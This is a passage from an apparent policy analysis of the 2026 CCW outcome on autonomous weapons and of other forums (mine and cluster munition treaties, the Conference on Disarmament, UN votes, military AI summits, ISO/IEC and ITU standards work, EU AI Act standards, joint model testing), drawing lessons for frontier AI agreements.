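Thursday's alternative, "consider and formulate", came from the 2023 mandate, so adopting it would have left the Group's task much the same. Friday's "framework protocol" puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework to which states add protocols. For a while that night the text kept a "presumption" that the instrument would be a protocol, but this disappeared too.

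The most important concession came before 2:00, when the majority stopped insisting on a binding instrument. Russia's reported objection to the word "negotiate" received more attention, but "elaborate" isn't always weak in UN documents. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution creating a committee to "elaborate" a cybercrime convention, which states adopted five years later. That committee knew from the start that it was drafting a convention, whereas the CCW's experts will have to recommend in 2028 whether their draft should become a binding protocol or something weaker.

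Even the original proposal would not have guaranteed a treaty. A mandate to negotiate a binding text would have forced Russia and the United States to discuss one for two years, but adopting the protocol in 2028 would still have required consensus. Either country could have let negotiations begin and then vetoed the protocol.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward", as did his foreign ministry in a statement reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Negotiators told NPR (*Killer robots*, 2026) that the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament could still function. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called the decision "pushing the can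 down the road for two more years". António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted negotiations to begin before the end of 2026, when he leaves office.

### What all those meetings cost

Delegates spent little of the thirteen years in formal meetings. Apart from informal consultations, the Group met for ten days in 2022 and ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. At that rate, it would have met for about a hundred days in its ten years of existence. If each meeting day in the last three years had two three-hour sessions, the 128 members shared 180 hours, or about 84 minutes each.

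The timetable, as well as the veto, may therefore explain some of the delay. The delegations that wrote the 1974 limit on nuclear tests in five weeks could resume a technical argument the next morning, while delegates in Geneva often had to wait months. More meetings would help with problems such as how to review a weapon after a software update, which is why the United States argued for more sessions. Panama's request for fewer days also makes sense if delegates would only repeat themselves.

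The talks cost very little compared with military spending. For a small foreign ministry, the main burden is losing its disarmament expert for two weeks a year, plus preparation time. The money and time are harder to justify if governments hold the meetings mainly to put off a decision.

### What the talks left behind

The most tangible gain from the talks is a shared set of terms. In 2013 CCW members had no agreed description of an autonomous weapon. They now have one that the United States, Russia, China and India accept, and the American delegate said it had "long eluded us". They also agree that lawful use requires control and human judgment.

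In November 2012 a Pentagon directive defined autonomous weapons in much the same terms as the Group did later, and required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A competent official could therefore have supplied the wording before the talks began. The delegates' achievement was getting so many governments to accept it, and even that took help from the chair. Colombia mentioned interpretative statements that the chair had made about the description on the last afternoon, so some governments may still read it differently.

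Negotiators on frontier AI could reuse only part of this vocabulary. A chatbot that helps plan a cyberattack, or an AI system that improves other AI systems, doesn't fit the description of a weapon that selects and attacks a target. The idea of control and human judgment is easier to apply outside autonomous weapons, and Trump and Xi used a similar idea in their promise on military decisions. The rolling text's rule against systems using machine learning to change their own mission addressed a problem that frontier AI also has, but the Group left it for later work.

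Delegations do seem to have gained expertise. Switzerland told the preparatory meeting that the CCW community had developed "substantial expertise and capacity", and Singapore credited the Group with bringing lawyers, soldiers and technical specialists together. Diplomats often offer such praise when thanking a chair, so the papers they wrote are better evidence. By 2024 Australia had held expert meetings on reviewing the legality of autonomous weapons, and Costa Rica, Mexico and Panama had written with Canada, Germany and Ireland about bias in the weapons. Small states without such weapons were contributing to a technical discussion that most delegations could barely have started ten years earlier.

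They mainly know the law of armed conflict and how a commander might apply it to a machine. That knowledge would help in talks about military uses of frontier AI, but would help much less in deciding how to measure a model's abilities or limit the computation used in training. The American proposal for technical subgroups also suggests that the full Group lacked the time to use all its expertise.

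The talks created no channel between rivals beyond the meetings. The United States suggested voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law to autonomous weapons, calling them a confidence-building measure. India wanted the Group to discuss how governments were carrying out the agreed elements at home. Either could develop into something like the annual reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but neither had by the end of the November conference. If an autonomous drone strikes the wrong ship, the rolling text does not require its owner to call the other side.

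The talks also did not test any procedure for checking compliance. France listed "verification measures" among the contents of the September report, according to the transcript of its interpreted statement. But the December draft contains only checks that a state carries out on itself, such as legal reviews and internal investigations. Outside checks would be difficult, because an inspector looking at a drone may be unable to tell whether a person or a program will choose its targets, and a software update can quickly change which one does.

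Governments could still have practised verification, as the seismologists did with earthquakes. Armies could have exchanged logs from training flights and tried to work out from them whether a person had chosen each target. They would have learned whether the logs could be trusted and what secrets sharing them exposed, without anyone having to accept a ban. Negotiators on frontier AI would find those results more useful than more text on human judgment, because they too have to learn what a rival's software does without seeing all of it.

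In den Bosch's drafting procedure is worth copying. He wrote a single text and postponed the question of its legal status, which allowed governments with opposite aims to agree on a good deal of substance. But the postponement also gave Russia and the United States something to resist in November, after the majority had already made its concessions on substance.

The evidence that trust grew is weaker. The United States once objected to discussing human control as a critical issue and now praises a text that requires it. Its position may have changed less than this suggests, because the Pentagon had required human judgment since 2012 and the final wording suited American policy better than earlier drafts did. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, and another round of late concessions followed in November. Russia and the United States could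 reasonably conclude from both episodes that if they wait until the last night, the majority will keep giving way. The talks gave diplomats practice, but opponents of a treaty may have learned more from it than supporters did.

### A text in reserve, or a longer delay

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called November's decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be viewed optimistically or pessimistically. Optimists can point to the agreed description and to a draft that covers much of what a treaty would need. If the United States and Russia changed their minds, delegates could build on this work, just as negotiators at Stockholm used NATO's old proposals once Gorbachev accepted inspections.

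NATO's proposals described what NATO wanted, so they were still useful when Soviet policy changed. The September report is weaker in this respect because it already includes the concessions that Russia and the United States demanded. If either government later became willing to accept more, treaty supporters would do better to return to the rolling text of December 2025 than to the consensus report. But other delegations could then object to reopening agreed language, especially the paragraphs they had fought hardest to change.

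Critics say thirteen years of talks produced nothing binding for a growing majority of states. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument by the middle of the November conference. Two-thirds of the CCW's members would be 86 states, so supporters might have won a vote if most of the 98 were members and would have voted yes. The veto clearly delayed a treaty among willing states, but it may not have delayed limits on the countries that matter most, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, and neither Russia nor the United States was ready to accept one.

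Both readings can be partly right, and the next two years should show which fits better. France and the United States have named technical gaps, including how to review weapons after they are modified. If the Group fills these gaps, it will have a more useful text in 2028, even if it hasn't decided the text's legal force. If delegates spend that time arguing over what counts as an instrument, the critics will have a much stronger case.

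The war in Ukraine and other conflicts may make the result less important either way. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said after the conference, and Project Ploughshares argues that innovation and fighting will continue while diplomats negotiate. Human Rights Watch cites growing reports of autonomous weapons in use. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike on their own had appeared in a few conflict zones but were not yet widespread, according to ABC News. The talks have fallen behind the technology, but rules could perhaps still be useful.

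A faster treaty, written around the machines that delegates imagined in 2014, might have missed the cheap drones that armies now use. By 2028 delegates should know much more about how autonomous weapons work and fail, but more armies will probably own them and have officers, factories and battle plans that depend on them.

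## Whether deadlock spreads or sends states elsewhere

After CCW members refused to ban anti-personnel landmines, states that wanted a ban wrote a treaty elsewhere in 1997. They did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. People who want to move negotiations on autonomous weapons out of the CCW hope to repeat this. But a deadlock can also last for decades without anyone finding a way around it. The Conference on Disarmament has negotiated no treaty since 1996.

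### Landmines and cluster munitions

In September 1995 CCW members met in Vienna to strengthen their 1980 protocol on mines. They needed two more sessions, and the amended protocol they adopted on 3 May 1996 was still weak. Anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them, now had to contain enough metal for a detector to find. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery had to self-destruct. But armies could still lay long-lasting mines in fenced and guarded areas, and governments could delay some requirements for nine years.

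That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. Austria supplied a draft. At the final negotiations in Oslo, two-thirds of the delegations could adopt a text, so the United States could not use a veto to win the exception it wanted for mines in Korea, and it did not sign. In December, 122 states signed the treaty, nineteen months after the CCW had adopted its protocol.

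The Ottawa treaty's negotiators drew a good deal from the CCW. The 1996 protocol covered only mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, and campaigners feared that an army would claim its mines had some other main purpose. The Ottawa treaty uses nearly the same definition without the word "primarily". Officials from Canada, Austria, Norway and other countries favouring a ban had got to know one another during the CCW sessions, and Canada announced its conference at the end of the last one. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network founded in 1992, had used the sessions to lobby delegates and publicise which governments supported a ban.

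Some of this would have been available without the CCW talks. The campaign was already three years old when the Vienna session opened, and Axworthy could have called his conference anyway. But the CCW's failure gave him an argument that other ministers couldn't easily dispute, and he had learned from the sessions whom to invite.

Cluster munitions are bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives, many of which fail to go off and later kill civilians. Israel used them heavily in southern Lebanon in August 2006. At a CCW review conference that November, several states proposed negotiations on the weapons, but the United States, Russia and others refused. Norway invited willing governments to Oslo, where 46 of them promised in February 2007 to finish a treaty by the end of 2008. Ninety-four states signed it that December.

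The second departure, the cluster munitions treaty, borrowed more from the mine treaty than from the CCW. Both treaties include a complete ban, deadlines for destroying stocks and clearing land, and help for victims. Norway and Austria were again among the leading governments. Steve Goose and Mary Wareham, both of Human Rights Watch, worked on the mine ban, the cluster munitions ban and then autonomous weapons. Their organisation helped found Stop Killer Robots, which by 2024 had more than 250 member groups in 70 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024).

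Norway's initiative also affected the CCW. In November 2007, with the Oslo talks under way, the United States and other holdouts accepted the CCW negotiations they had refused a year earlier. By 2011 the members had a draft that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and let states keep newer ones that met certain conditions. American officials said the ban would cover more than a third of their stockpile. This time the supporters of strict rules used the veto. About fifty states, most of which had signed the Oslo treaty, objected that the draft would give legal approval to weapons they had just outlawed, and the talks collapsed that November.

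Critics of the draft protocol may have been right that it required little, since armies were going to retire many of their oldest cluster munitions anyway. But the states outside the Oslo treaty held most of the world's stocks, and they have accepted no specific limits on these weapons since. In 2017 the Pentagon abandoned a plan to stop using its less reliable cluster munitions, and in 2023 the United States began sending some to Ukraine. Even a weak protocol might have prevented some of this.

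### What the CCW could agree on

The CCW's successes suggest that deadlock on one weapon doesn't automatically spread to the next. Members adopted the ban on blinding lasers at the same Vienna session that failed to reach agreement on mines. The Pentagon had announced a few weeks earlier that it would not develop lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the protocol allows range-finders and other lasers that might damage someone's eyes by accident. Armies had stockpiled millions of mines and made plans that relied on them, but hardly any armies needed blinding lasers.

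In 2003, six years after the Ottawa treaty, CCW members adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war. After a conflict, each party has to clear unexploded munitions from territory it controls and share records of what it fired and where. Many of the duties apply only as far as feasible, and the protocol bans no weapon. Still, it shows that states that had gone outside the CCW to ban mines could return and agree there on a related subject.

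| Agreement | Where states negotiated it | Main requirement | United States, Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | CCW | No use or transfer | All joined |
| Amended mines protocol, 1996 | CCW | Detectable mines, limits on placement | All joined |
| Mine ban, 1997 | Ottawa process | No use, production or stocks | None joined |
| Explosive remnants, 2003 | CCW | Clearance and records | All joined |
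| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Oslo process | No use, production or stocks | None joined |

The three largest military powers accepted everything in the table that the CCW produced and nothing that other states wrote elsewhere. These powers had refused a ban before the forum changed, so the move didn't drive them away. Other states negotiated outside the CCW because of that refusal, accepting narrower membership in exchange for stricter rules.

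### How the Conference on Disarmament stayed stuck

The Conference on Disarmament negotiated its last treaty, the nuclear test ban, but could not adopt it because India blocked the text in August 1996. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it the next month by 158 votes to 3. The treaty still cannot take effect without India's consent.

The conference's 65 members must agree on a programme of work every year. Four subjects have dominated the argument: a ban on producing fissile material (plutonium and enriched uranium) for weapons, nuclear disarmament, weapons in space, and promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. The United States wanted to negotiate on fissile material but not on space. China refused to start on fissile material without talks on space, and many states without nuclear weapons insisted on nuclear disarmament. Each government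 delayed talks on a subject that others wanted in the hope of getting talks on its own.

Linking subjects this way can help when governments will accept a loss on one for a gain on another. If they won't, it makes failure more likely. Suppose each of the four subjects has an 80% chance of being acceptable to every member, independently of the others. If each is decided separately, about three should go ahead on average. If all four must go ahead together, the chance that any of them does is about 41% (0.8⁴).

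But linkage was only part of the problem. China relaxed its demand on space in 2003, and the following year the United States decided that a ban on producing fissile material could not be effectively verified. Barack Obama reversed that decision, and in May 2009 the members at last adopted a programme that covered all four subjects. Pakistan then kept them from carrying it out because it feared that a halt in production would leave India with a permanently larger stock of material. Pakistan had had little need to block the talks earlier because other governments were already doing so.

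In December 2025 the General Assembly was still inviting the conference to set up a working group on space "as early as possible", according to the UN. Reaching Critical Will recorded 177 votes for the resolution on preventing an arms race in space and 2 against. Many governments still value the conference, including Türkiye, which reaffirms in a UN transcript from November 2025 that it is valuable as the only multilateral body of its kind.

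Members of the conference still reached some agreements elsewhere. In April 2010, while the conference was stuck again, the United States and Russia signed the New START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. Other members wrote the treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. But nobody has negotiated a ban on producing fissile material in another forum. Willing states could write one in a year or two, but they would mostly be states that don't make the material for weapons, and Pakistan would go on producing it. Of all these agreements, a fissile material ban most resembles a limit on the computation used to train frontier AI, because both restrict an ingredient that only a few countries produce or use in large amounts.

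### Autonomous weapons in the General Assembly

Governments had begun discussing autonomous weapons outside the CCW well before the November 2026 review conference. The Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports that many complained to the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that the Group of Governmental Experts had made no notable progress. The General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state could stop it from taking up the subject. Its disarmament committee votes first each autumn, and the full Assembly then confirms the result.

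| Year | Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Small changes in these totals mean little, because delegations sometimes miss a vote. In 2024, Botswana, Grenada and three other states voted yes in the full Assembly after not doing so in committee, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Support was already near its maximum in 2023.

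The American position changed much more. In 2023 the United States voted in favour while China, Israel and Iran abstained, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). By 2025 it was voting against, alongside Russia.

The resolutions have also asked for progressively more. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* explains that the first requested a report from the Secretary-General and the second created talks in New York that every UN member could join. These talks brought in dozens of countries outside the CCW. But the Assembly did not try to replace the CCW. In its 2025 resolution, it called the rolling text "a significant milestone" and urged the Group to finish it. So far the New York talks have mainly put pressure on the CCW talks in Geneva.

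The Assembly could go further and open treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear ban. Supporters already have a draft text, and the number of states ready to negotiate from it rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But their joint statement referred to negotiations "within the CCW", and some may not be willing to negotiate from the draft in another forum. Voting for a discussion also commits a government to much less than joining a treaty does. About 100 countries backed the push for rules in November 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), far fewer than the 163 that had voted for the resolution a month earlier.

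The Assembly has passed separate resolutions on other military uses of AI. In 2025 it approved a three-day meeting on these uses for 2026. The United States, which had supported a similar resolution in 2024, voted against this one, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. American diplomats said the resolution risked leading down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

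The United States and Russia also opposed a UN resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, which passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The resolution went further than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement because its text, as given in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), covers command, control and communications as a whole. The two leaders' agreement did little to win American support for this broader rule.

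### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea tried a looser format in February 2023, when they held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. Governments could decline to endorse the summit's non-binding text, but they could not stop others from endorsing it. About 60 endorsed it, including the United States and China. Israel attended but did not endorse it, and the hosts had not invited Russia.

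About 60 governments also endorsed the Seoul text of September 2024, which included a pledge on nuclear weapons, but China declined. In February 2026, at the third summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, and the United States and China declined. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine.

No country could veto a text at the summits, so they could always produce one, but over three years they lost the support of both countries with the most advanced military AI. A change in those countries' interests or policies explains this better than deadlock in Geneva does, because China and the United States endorsed the first text when the CCW talks were already stuck. The second Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, turned against multilateral rules on military AI in the General Assembly, at the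 summit and in the CCW. Yet in November 2026 Trump was willing to agree with Xi that humans should stay involved in major military decisions. His government seems to object mainly to rules that most of the world would help to write and interpret.

### Treaties without the largest armies

The mine treaty achieved a good deal without those armies. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines has almost ended. Some governments outside the treaty also changed their behaviour. In 2014 the United States said it would stop using anti-personnel mines except in defence of South Korea. The first Trump administration cancelled that policy in 2020, Biden restored it in 2022, and in November 2024 he approved a shipment of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. The treaty probably made American leaders more reluctant to use the mines, but it could not bind them.

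Russia never joined the mine ban treaty, and after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine some of its neighbours decided they needed mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would withdraw, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Ukraine declared that it was suspending the mine treaty, although the treaty has no provision for this. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. About 160 states remain members, but several governments that felt directly threatened by Russia were unwilling to stay bound by a ban it had never accepted.

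A mine treaty is useful even with so many absences, because a country that stops laying mines protects its own farmers whatever Russia does. A limit on frontier AI works differently if the main danger is that someone somewhere builds a system people cannot control. Suppose three countries could build one, and each has a 20% chance of doing so within some period. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If one of the three gives up its programme, the chance falls to 36%, provided the others don't speed up to take advantage. A treaty signed only by 160 countries that could never have built the system would leave the chance at 49%.

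Countries without frontier models have some influence. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory they need. If these suppliers agreed to sell only to developers that accepted inspection, they could slow down the developers that refused. Suppliers couldn't do this with mines, because almost any army can make them. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military support, and ASML uses American components, so they are unlikely to try this against Washington's wishes.

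Leaving an AI treaty could also be more dangerous than leaving the mine treaty. A member can leave the mine treaty with six months' notice if it is not at war, but it may then have to rebuild factories and stocks. A country that had stopped training large models under an AI treaty would still have its chips and data centres, and six months might be long enough to train a new model. Its rivals would have to assume so, and might restart their own programmes the day it gave notice.

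Negotiators face a similar choice when they set the rules for bringing a treaty into force. The mine treaty needed ratification by any 40 states and took effect in March 1999, fifteen months after it was signed. The test ban needs ratification by 44 named states and has not taken effect after thirty years. A frontier AI agreement that copied the mine treaty's rule could start quickly without the countries it was meant to restrain, while one that named those countries would again give each of them a veto.

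Canada and Norway moved their negotiations out of the CCW to get away from the governments that objected, but a frontier AI agreement would need the objecting governments to sign. Leaving a blocked UN forum could still help if the talks moved to a smaller group that included the United States and China. Those two could bring an agreement into force as soon as both accepted it and admit other countries later, which is how the draft treaty on superintelligence would work. The majorities in the General Assembly could do little to make either country negotiate, but if both did, they could use the text and technical work from the blocked forum.

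## Technical standards bodies and joint testing

American and Chinese experts have been writing AI standards together since April 2018, when a new committee called SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission run it jointly. No country can veto a text there, so the committee has avoided a deadlock like the one that has held up disarmament talks in Geneva. But its standards are voluntary, and a government gives up little by accepting them. Nine countries and the European Union have also formed a network to test advanced AI models together. Its work is much closer to frontier AI than SC 42's, but China isn't a member.

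### How countries agree on a standard

ISO and IEC brought a common rulebook into force on 5 October 2026, as ISO (2026) had announced in May. Under these rules (ISO/IEC, 2026), a standard goes through several rounds of drafting and voting. The process usually begins when a national standards institute submits a proposal with a first draft or an outline. Countries then have up to twelve weeks to vote. Approval requires two-thirds of the participating members that vote. A country that votes against has to give a reason, or its vote doesn't count.

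Experts nominated by the members write a working draft. Once they agree, the committee gives all its members at least eight weeks to comment on the draft and must respond to every comment. The chair then decides whether there is consensus, which doesn't require unanimity. If an important group keeps objecting, the committee's leaders must try in good faith to satisfy it, but they can go ahead if they fail. Such opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", and a dissatisfied member can only appeal.

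Every national body can vote on the finished draft, and again over six weeks if experts make technical changes after the first vote. Approval requires a two-thirds majority, and no more than a quarter of the votes cast can be against the text. The second condition can matter more. If 40 participating members and nobody else voted, 27 votes in favor would meet the two-thirds requirement, but 13 votes against would defeat the text because the limit would be ten. The United States and China have one vote each, so they couldn't block the text even by voting together.

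ISO and IEC now cancel a project if it doesn't reach its final approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. That is a long time in AI, but experts can publish a technical specification more quickly, after a single eight-week vote on the draft. Committees may even publish specifications with competing technical solutions, as long as they don't conflict with existing standards. This lets work continue despite a disagreement, but doesn't resolve it.

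SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The organisation writes an AI policy, puts named people in charge, assesses the risks and considers how its systems could affect individuals and society. It then chooses safeguards, explains why it left out any that the standard lists, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

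A certified company decides how much risk to accept, so it can still train any model it likes. The records it has to keep could help an inspector check compliance with a limit on training, since they may show who approved a project and which dangers the approvers considered. But the inspector would need another rule to establish that the project was too large.

### Americans and Chinese in the same committee

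The United States and China both gained something when SC 42 was set up. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) says the committee's parent body created it at a meeting in Vladivostok and made an American, Wael William Diab, its chair. He is due to stay until the end of 2027. China hosted the first meeting. DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018) explains that the Chinese government felt it had missed the chance to write the internet's rules and didn't want to miss it again with AI. It also hoped for prestige, patent royalties and a leading role in governing AI safety and ethics.

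Chinese experts have since done a good deal of the work. More than 100 of them had registered with SC 42 by December 2025, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), which describes a conference held that month by the committee's Chinese counterpart. The report comes from SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert to China. Chinese experts chaired two of the committee's five working groups, had led six published standards and were leading another five. One of the published standards deals with whether people can take control of an automated AI system, and one in progress covers the risks of generative AI. American and Chinese experts have therefore already worked on some of the vocabulary that a frontier AI agreement would need.

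On 20 September 2024 about 60 people joined an online meeting, held outside the committee, to compare how the United States and China organise their standards work (ANSI, 2024). ANSI, the American national standards institute, had signed a cooperation agreement with its Chinese partner the year before. Laura Lindsay of Microsoft explained the American system. Fourteen months later, at a meeting in Chengdu, China, SC 42's parent body chose her as its chair for 2027 to 2029, subject to final approval (ISO/IEC JTC 1). Her selection shows that contacts and experience carry over within standards work. Better evidence of spillover would be the two governments asking people like her to help negotiate a limit on AI.

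China uses the finished texts selectively. SESEC reports that a Chinese standard published in October 2025 follows an ISO/IEC text on how to manage risk but adds its own method for grading risk. Alibaba Cloud employees who were contributing to the international text on generative AI also drafted a Chinese version. They borrowed the framework but expected to change the technical content so much that their version would not count as an adoption of the international standard. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the Chinese version first.

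At the same conference, Yang Lei, an official at the institute that runs the Chinese committee, said China was moving towards a "closed-loop AI ecosystem", with its own chips, models and tests. If so, American and Chinese engineers may continue to use the same headings for tests that measure different things. A shared framework would still help negotiators understand each other's rules, but they would have to compare the actual tests before relying on a result.

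### The Cold War record

*Engineering rules*, JoAnne Yates and Craig Murphy's history of standard-setting since 1880, supports a more hopeful view. It describes a private, voluntary process that engineers built partly to establish themselves as a profession. According to an MIT Sloan account of the book, many of them believed that standards were too important for politics to influence, and they held on to this belief through two world wars. After 1945 the British engineer Charles Le Maistre worked to bring Germany and Japan into ISO and to keep the Soviet Union from leaving. A Soviet official served as ISO's president in the late 1970s.

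Shipping containers are the book's most famous example. Olle Sturén, a Swedish engineer who became ISO's secretary-general, wanted containers that would fit any country's ships, trains and lorries. Governments on both sides of the Cold War stood to gain, and from the 1970s Soviet railways earned money by carrying containers between Japan and western Europe.

With colour television, by contrast, European countries split between rival standards. In 1965 France and the Soviet Union agreed to promote SECAM, a French system, while West Germany backed its own, PAL. The following year, delegates to the radio committee of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, failed to agree on a single European system. For decades most of eastern Europe used SECAM and most of western Europe used PAL. Governments cared about their manufacturers and their prestige,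 and a television set could work perfectly well without matching those across the border, whereas a shipping container is much less useful if it doesn't fit the next country's trains.

Engineers may therefore have kept politics out of their work most easily where incompatible products would have hurt everyone. It's hard to find an arms control agreement that depended on engineers' cooperation. The test-ban negotiators used the seismologists' data trials, and the Stockholm inspectors followed rules that diplomats and soldiers had written. Rivals could still work together at ISO, but this seems to have had little effect on what they agreed elsewhere.

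Its committees are still unusually good at keeping rivals involved. ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42's parent body, listed the United States, China and Russia as voting members in May 2026, more than four years after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Russian government could cooperate on software vocabulary while fighting a war because neither activity made the other harder.

### Chinese proposals at the ITU

The members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) are governments, although companies can take part in its technical work. Its standards have caused more obvious political disputes. In 2019 the Chinese company Huawei proposed work on a new set of internet protocols called New IP, with support from China's industry ministry and state telecoms companies. Huawei argued that the existing protocols couldn't guarantee the speed and reliability that uses such as remote surgery would need. American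 and European opponents feared the design would give governments more control over users. They also thought changes to the internet's protocols should be made in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group of engineers that maintains many of them. The ITU's study groups did not take the proposal forward.

The Financial Times reported the same year that Chinese companies were also shaping ITU standards for facial recognition. Poorer countries often adopt ITU standards as national policy because they have few experts to write their own, so a standard can help its author sell equipment as well as settle a technical question. Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes similar rewards elsewhere, with a company whose patented technology becomes the standard getting a head start and collecting royalties. China took part in 465 of ISO's committees and subcommittees in 2005 and in 668 later.

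These disputes have not prevented agreement at the ITU. At its conference in Doha in November 2026, 179 member states reached consensus on priorities that included AI (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). They did so without settling the ITU's role in governing the internet, which governments had disputed beforehand and which was still unclear at the end, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

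Political disputes can also interrupt technical work. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of American technology to Huawei. Many American companies weren't sure whether their engineers could still discuss technical details in meetings that Huawei attended, and some held back. This left Huawei with more influence over the standards, so in 2020 the department made an exception for standards work, which it widened in 2022. The exception suggests that standards bodies survive political conflict partly because staying away hurts a country's own companies.

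Standards work was never free of politics, so it is harder to say whether it has become more political. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli drew on surveys of American and European companies and found that European companies often had more influence in ISO and IEC because their national systems were better at agreeing on a position early. Americans were complaining about European dominance well before they worried about China's. Counting Chinese committee posts therefore can't show that standards work has become more political. Researchers could better test this by comparing votes over several decades to see whether countries now divide more often along political lines.

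### Europe's missed deadlines

The EU's AI Act has put JTC 21, a committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, under much more pressure than usual. The committee is writing the standards that explain how companies can comply with the Act's rules for high-risk AI, which cover systems that sort job applications, mark exams or assess people for loans. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard, regulators will presume that a company following it meets the parts of the law that the standard covers.

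According to SESEC, JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told a Chinese audience that the committee had more than 1,000 experts from over 25 countries and worked with SC 42. JTC 21 easily reused SC 42's vocabulary by adopting its standard on AI terminology, but much of the other content didn't carry over. ISO/IEC 42001 mainly helps an organisation manage its own risks and goals, whereas the AI Act protects the health, safety and rights of the people AI systems affect. JTC 21 therefore had to write a separate standard for the quality systems that the Act requires.

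The standards were due in August 2025 but slipped into 2026, according to the newsletter adamleonsmith. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules (Euronews, 2025). Its proposal would have let the rules start earlier if the standards were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

| High-risk AI systems | Original start | New start |
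|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in employment or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The missing standards were one important reason for the delay. Pinsent Masons explains that the extra time was for officials to prepare standards, guidelines and other tools. The Commission was also trying to cut the cost of digital regulation, and many companies wanted fewer rules, so they might have asked for a delay even if the standards had arrived on time. Because the dates are fixed, another late standard won't automatically postpone the law again.

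JTC 21 evidently wasn't fast, despite its size and experience. Its standards affect which products companies can sell and how much they must spend on testing, so companies have more reason to argue over each sentence than they would in a voluntary text. Trade unions and consumer groups have an interest too. The drafts are confidential (ETUC, *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025), so outsiders can't easily see what the arguments are about.

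The EU used a different procedure for the most capable models. Independent experts wrote a code of practice for general-purpose AI in under a year, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025, about two months late. Most leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused. A small group of authors with a deadline could evidently produce usable rules for frontier AI faster than a large committee, although the code is less detailed than a technical standard and is based on a law that EU governments had already passed.

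### Joint tests of AI models

Governments began setting up AI safety institutes in 2023 to study and test advanced models, and in November 2024 they formed an international network. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members have run three joint tests to find out whether institutes in different countries can test a model in comparable ways.

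| Exercise | Models | What the institutes tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, several languages, and whether answers stayed true to a supplied text |
| February 2025 | Two models with published weights | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Open and closed models working as agents | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity |

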